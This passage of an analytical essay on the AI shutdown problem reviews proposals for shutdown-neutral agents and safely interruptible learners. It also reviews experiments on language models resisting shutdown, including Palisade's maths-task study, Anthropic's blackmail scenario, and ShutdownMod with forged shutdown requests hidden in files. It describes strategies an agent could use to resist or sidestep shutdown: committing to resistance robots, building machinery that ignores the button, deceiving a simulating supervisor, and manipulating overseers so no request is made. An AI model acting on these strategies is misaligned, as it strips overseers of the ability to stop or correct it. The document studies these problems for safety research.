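An agent with preferential gaps may be open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves it worse off. It might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than mint with chips. An agent that foresaw this could have reason to fill in its missing preferences. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan and stick to it, never accepting plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but a designer only needs to be able to train the agent to behave this way.

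*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a more worrying strategy, which it calls "trammelling". Suppose A1 has a 20% chance, A2 has a 30% chance, and B, the outcome with a press, has a 50% chance. The agent commits in advance to causing a press whenever A1 would have happened, and to preventing one equally often when B would have happened, so that A2 happens instead. A press is still 50% likely, but A1 never happens, and the overseer no longer decides when to press.

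In a comment on the post, Thornley replied that trammelling can fill gaps in an agent's preferences but can't reverse existing ones, such as a preference for allowing shutdown over resisting it at a loss. This answers the worry about simple resistance. But the strategy above improves the outcome when the button isn't pressed and leaves it unchanged when it is, so a neutral agent prefers the strategy if it involves no loss.

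Thornley accepted in 2025 that neutral agents can manage the news in this way. In his example, an agent has earned $2 and will see a coin toss. After a bad toss, it will stay on for another step but earn nothing. After a good one, it would earn $3 in that step, but people will probably shut it down first. Its expected total, given that it reaches the extra step, is $2.50. If it builds a robot that resists shutdown after a good toss, that expected total rises to $3.33, because reaching the extra step is now better evidence of a good toss. If the agent weights the two trajectory lengths equally, it would pay about 40 cents for the robot. A CDT agent would do the same, because the expected totals are conditional on the trajectory's length, not on the agent's act.

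He expects this to cause little trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself before the toss, because afterwards it would again refuse to pay for resistance. Building the robot wouldn't be worthwhile if it cost $1. A neutral agent would also choose a cheap, obvious method over a more expensive secret one, even if the obvious method made immediate shutdown 99% likely. These replies are weakest for software agents, which may be able to commit themselves with a few lines of code.

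Conditioning on length causes another problem if surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence to the agent that it is powerful. In the paperclip example, suppose an agent that resists and stays on would expect 10 paperclips from the second step. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips if the agent is shut down early and 10 if it stays on, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3. Neutrality no longer rules out resistance, and Neutrality+ with equal weights favours it, with a total of 10 against 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make an attempt too feeble to matter. Scoring acts under an intervention on length would remove both problems, but POST training isn't designed to make agents do that.

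### Side effects and subagents

A neutral agent can still prevent shutdown by accident, for example by building its factory on top of the button. Thornley recommends several independent switches to guard against this. The agent may also make shutdown less likely when it influences people for other reasons. A commenter on the post imagines an AI that makes money for its owner by persuading the government to pay a stipend to everyone who runs such an AI, which also gives them a reason to leave it on.

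Whether a neutral agent resists being turned off also depends on how shutdown is defined. Thornley counts only a specific signal as shutdown and lets the agent use resources to avoid other kinds of incapacitation, so that a neutral robot will avoid being hit by a car. But the agent may then have reason to stop an overseer who cuts the power without sending the signal, because that doesn't count as shutdown either.

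Thornley argues that an agent's easiest way to create subagents is to copy itself, and its copies would be neutral too. Making a capable subagent that isn't neutral would require new training, which people could watch for. This argument is less reassuring if the agent can start another developer's model or leave a simple program running. If its goal counts paperclips made after its own shutdown, it has reason to build machinery that ignores the button, since that would raise its total if it were shut down early. POST doesn't remove this incentive, because it allows preferences between options of the same length, and building the machinery need not change when the agent is shut down.

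### The safety tax

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform too badly, a loss he calls a *safety tax*. In his example, a gridworld lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and gives it time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a DReST agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. The DReST agent still gets the top performance score, because the measure compares its result only with the best possible result for the length it chose. With two possible lengths, such an agent loses at most half of what it could have collected, but with ten it could lose up to 90%.

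Thorstad compares a POST agent's reasoning to the argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will be richer if you don't, whether or not you go to jail. That argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already discussed a similar case and argued that a POST agent doesn't make this mistake, because it doesn't prefer the longer trajectory in the way that a taxpayer prefers to stay out of jail. This defends the agent's consistency, but its users may well prefer the longer trajectory.

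The gridworld overstates the drawback of neutrality in one respect. A neutral agent chooses lengths at random only when it can fix them for certain, which Thornley expects to happen in training but not in deployment, so a deployed agent can invest and plan ahead. But his example of recklessness shows that the drawback can be larger than in the gridworld. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and earns another $100 if it is still on afterwards. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely and working makes it 1% likely, so working earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down afterwards.

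Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This answer works well for mistakes that people can reverse, but poorly for an act that does lasting harm before anyone reaches the switch. Retraining also doesn't help an honest agent that ought to take a minute to ask for more time to finish a job, because neutrality rules out giving up anything to extend its operation.

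Whether neutrality is worth any performance lost depends partly on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown, which Thorstad thinks nobody has established. The size of the loss is also unknown. Cullen and colleagues measured performance only within each length of operation, and left for later work how much neutral agents achieve overall.

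## Testing trained systems for shutdown resistance

A designer can specify an objective and a decision theory on paper, but a trained system learns how to make decisions during training. If people interrupt it then, it also learns from the interruptions.

### What interruptions teach

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it indoors. Trips outside therefore earn only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead.

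Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. After a press, the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as stopping all movement, with probability θ. This probability rises towards 1 over time but starts lower, because an agent that always stopped at the same point could never explore beyond it. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it eventually learns to choose what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This is a form of effective disbelief that comes from the learning rule instead of the reward.

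Q-learning has this property and a similar algorithm called Sarsa doesn't. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows action a in state s. After each step, which earns r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the best action available in s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′.

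If an operator forces the agent to stop in the next state, s′, Sarsa uses the forced stop in its update, so it learns lower values for states where interruptions happen. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value in s′, even if the operator prevented the agent from taking it.

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the discount factor γ is 0.5. The agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also alternate between two states and earn 1 at every step, which is worth 2, but an operator interrupts it in the second state. If at least half of the interruptions take effect, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still values moving at 2.

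*Safe-Sarsa* repairs this by changing one term, drawing a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the operator forced. It converges to the same choices as Q-learning. The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can reach every state from every other and keeps trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, so great ability doesn't by itself rule out safe interruptibility.

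They left three questions open. One is whether policy-search algorithms, which adjust the whole policy to raise its score, can easily be made safely interruptible. Another is whether θ can rise to 1 faster while keeping some guarantee that learning converges. The last is how to handle interruptions the agent knows about in advance, such as one every night at 2 a.m. The agent should then prepare for the interruption, but a safely interruptible agent acts as if it won't happen.

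### Agents whose actions someone modifies

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any case where the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose. They add a function P(a | π, s) to the usual model of reinforcement learning. It gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent an overseer who simulates the agent and intervenes if the simulation misbehaves.

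An algorithm's response depends on what it optimises:

- *Evolution strategies*, a kind of policy search, look for the policy with the highest E[total reward | policy = π]. They take every modification into account.
- Q-learning and *virtual Sarsa*, which resembles Safe-Sarsa, act as if every chosen action will be carried out.
- *Empirical Sarsa*, the ordinary version, takes account of modifications at later steps but not at the current one.

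The evolution-strategy objective has the same form as updateless EDT, since both condition on the agent's whole policy. An overseer can therefore influence what an evolution strategy learns by testing a copy of the agent.

Langlois and Everitt tested this with an agent that chooses between a real task and a simulated one. The agent earns 2 for doing the real task honestly and 0 for doing the simulated one honestly, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 to either. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. They also used two small gridworlds, one with an off switch that the agent can disable and one with a bottle of whisky that earns a small reward but makes later moves erratic.

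| Algorithm | Simulation test | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Exploits the flaw in both tasks, gets caught | Leaves it on | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | Exploits the flaw in both tasks, gets caught | Leaves it on | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulated task, exploits the flaw | Disables it | Avoids |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves honestly when simulated, exploits the flaw in the real task | Disables it | Avoids |

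Evolution strategies earned the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learner because its failures expose the flaw. But the Q-learner ignores anything that changes its actions, which is why it drinks the whisky as well as why it leaves the off switch enabled. A designer can correct the whisky behavior by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, but only by knowing in advance which changes the agent should ignore.

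These results are for small agents and do not transfer directly to language models. Developers first train language models to predict text, then commonly reinforce responses that score well. The second stage resembles policy search more than Q-learning, so there is little reason to expect language models to ignore interruptions by default. Researchers also have to test language models to find out which decision theory they follow.

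### Which decision theory language models follow

DTBench, a benchmark from Redwood Research, contains 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them. Of these questions, 407 test capability and have correct answers, and 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and others with first showing, in 2025, that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to EDT. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

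This trend doesn't show that the models follow EDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's evaluation, reports that the model says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. A co-author of the benchmark replied that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost every question in the set, so the trend could equally be towards FDT. Only a few questions, including some like Parfit's hitchhiker, separate ordinary EDT from updateless theories. Of 17 questions examined on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, 13 have the same recommended answer under EDT and FDT, so those disagreements aren't evidence for FDT either.

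*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal poll, found that the major models take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking-lesion problem. FDT recommends both choices, but so do some refinements of EDT. According to the post, the models may simply be repeating what people who write about decision theory online tend to say.

A model's advice about a puzzle may also differ from what it does when it has something to gain. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, with a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. They took ten samples at each score.

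- Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. It tended to reason, as a CDT agent would, that it had no control over the other player's choice.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of samples, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.
- GPT-4o mixed the two choices at every score.

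The models mostly wrote about their own payoffs and seldom about the players' joint welfare, so their cooperation looks more like evidential reasoning than altruism. But three models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores based on random noise. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. So some of the cooperation may be a reaction to the prompt's wording rather than to evidence about what the other player will do.

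### Shutdown during a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

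When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the instruction added that models should comply even if this interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued that it was unclear which instruction the models should follow. They ran 1,000 episodes per condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. Their test was stricter than that of Schlatter and colleagues because they counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance.

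| What the model knew | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Complying has priority over the maths problems | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace it after its machine is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has finished the problems | 100% |

The clearer instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 samples. Gemini's reasoning partly supports the explanation. It included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning, and in 89% of the smaller number with one. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume that the announcement is part of the game.

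Critics replied in the comments that this doesn't refute the original worry, because a model that works around a shutdown to finish its maths behaves as Omohundro's argument predicts, even if it has no lasting goal of survival. Clear instructions may only outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One critic doubted that developers could list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. Nanda and Rajamanoharan accept that their instructions may not work elsewhere, and conclude only that this environment provides little evidence of self-preservation for its own sake. Their 1,000 compliant episodes are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

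In a different experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 4 fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post pointed out that most of the models Anthropic tested still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would share their goals. This result is harder to explain by unclear priorities between a task and a shutdown request. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the scenario.

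### Shutdown requests in recorded work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested compliance on a much larger scale. They took records of an agent's work, cut each one off at some point, inserted a shutdown request and logged the model's next response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask to have the request's digital signature checked. The team tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three datasets, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

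The rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. It was 1.4% on SWE-chat, a set of real developers' conversations with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without any way to verify the request, with 300 tests per model on each. They also hid forged shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks.

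| Model | SWE-bench, can verify | SWE-bench, can't verify | Terminal-Bench, can verify | Terminal-Bench, can't verify | Stops on forged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
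| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without verification, a model that obeys genuine requests is often easy to stop with a forged one. Gemini ignored only 4% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench but obeyed 26 of the 32 forgeries. Qwen obeyed no forgeries but ignored almost half of the genuine requests. A tester who measures only compliance with genuine requests would therefore give a good score to a model that a forged request in a file could switch off.

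A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% described the request as suspicious, though few of these models used the signature check. Between 12% and 26% of non-compliant responses in each dataset put the task first. Others said the work was nearly finished, including 14.4% on SWE-bench. One model was told to stop in a warning about its token budget but treated the warning as a deadline, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. Stated reasons don't establish why a model kept going, but they suggest that developers might need different remedies for different models.

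Verification didn't remove all resistance. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the check confirmed the signature. Some of these may be mistakes, because 18.5% of the non-compliant responses there agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models issued another command, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

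Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models judged how likely each transcript was to have come from an evaluation. Their average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Tests built from recorded work, like SWE-chat, therefore seem more realistic, although the judges' estimates don't show what the tested models believed.

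Biyani and colleagues note that their tests begin when the request arrives, so a model that manipulated its overseer into never making that request would get a perfect score. The lying agent in the three-step model would pass for this reason. The tests also cover only goals given in the prompt, not goals a model may have acquired in training.

### Thorstad's reading of the evidence

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. He denies that this gives much support to the claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He has four reasons for caution about the results of Schlatter and colleagues:

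1. The task involved no catastrophe, or even significant harm.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. Once the instructions were clear, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, one model out of thirteen.
4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the resistance in three models with still clearer instructions.

ShutdownMod, which came out a few months after Thorstad's paper, weakens his second and third reasons because it found some non-compliance in every model and all three datasets. But the low rates support his view that widespread resistance isn't the norm when requests are clear and models can verify them. His first reason still applies, since nobody has tested models on a task where carrying on would be catastrophic, and how they respond when told to stop a software repair may be a poor guide to what they would do in such a case. They might stop more readily if they understood the danger,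 as Thorstad expects of agents that care about people, or resist more if they had a stronger goal.

### A test that separates the decision theories

None of these shutdown experiments shows which decision theory a model follows. Shutdown in them doesn't depend on a prediction of the model's choice or on what its copies do, so CDT, EDT and FDT agents with the same goals and beliefs would respond alike. A model that keeps working may value the task, misunderstand its instructions or doubt the request's authority.

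A test that includes such a prediction is feasible. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Newcomb problems need nothing fantastic if the predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. With a language model, the tester can run a copy on the same prompt and use its choice as the prediction. The tester first measures how often the copy and the tested model agree, then tells the tested model the measured rate.

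The test could use the payoffs from the earlier worked cases and compare five situations. In the first three, the model decides whether to tamper with its off switch for a small gain. In the last two, someone has pressed the switch and the model decides whether to comply.

| How the overseer decides on shutdown | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin in advance | Tampers | Tampers | Tampers |
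| Forecasts tampering in advance | Tampers | Leaves switch | Leaves switch |
| Checks for tampering afterwards | Leaves switch | Leaves switch | Leaves switch |
| Presses whatever the forecast | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Presses only if the forecast is compliance | Complies | Complies | Resists |

Situations where all three theories agree serve as controls. If a model leaves the switch alone after a coin toss, it may have learned to avoid tampering in general, in which case leaving the switch alone after a forecast is not evidence that it follows EDT or FDT. Tampering even when the overseer checks afterwards may mean that the model did not process the payoffs correctly, or that its choices do not depend on them.

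The tester should also vary the accuracy of the forecast. EDT and FDT agents should stop tampering at the thresholds found earlier, 55% for a gain of 1 and 75% for a gain of 5, while a CDT agent tampers at every accuracy. A model that reacts only to the word "forecast", as some of Kundu and colleagues' models may have reacted to "similarity", is unlikely to change its choice at both thresholds.

Similarity scores are harder to interpret because they don't specify what a player does when it doesn't match. In the earlier case of two copies that can report each other, suppose a model expects the other copy to match its choice with probability m. If it expects a non-matching copy to do the opposite, evidential reasoning favours silence when m is above 55%. If it expects a non-matching copy to report, as most models in Kundu and colleagues' study assumed of a non-matching player, the threshold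 falls to 10%. A forecast of tampering doesn't have this ambiguity because it is either right or wrong.

Several details could spoil the test:

- The prompt must allow both options. If it gives shutdown priority over everything else, a model that follows instructions will comply in every situation, whatever its decision theory.
- In the last two situations, the model must choose after the press. A CDT agent that could commit itself before the forecast would also choose to resist.
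- An FDT agent that resists will rarely face a press that depends on a forecast of compliance, so the tester needs enough runs to include mistaken forecasts.
- Ten samples per situation are too few. Even if a model makes the same choice ten times out of ten, it might make that choice only about 74% of the time.
- The model may recognise Newcomb's problem and give the answer it has read. Placing the choice inside recorded work, as ShutdownMod does, would make this less likely.

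The five situations also can't distinguish updateless EDT from FDT, or ordinary EDT from updating FDT. The saboteur's letter would distinguish ordinary EDT from updating FDT, but it requires a much more accurate predictor than a copy of a language model is likely to be.
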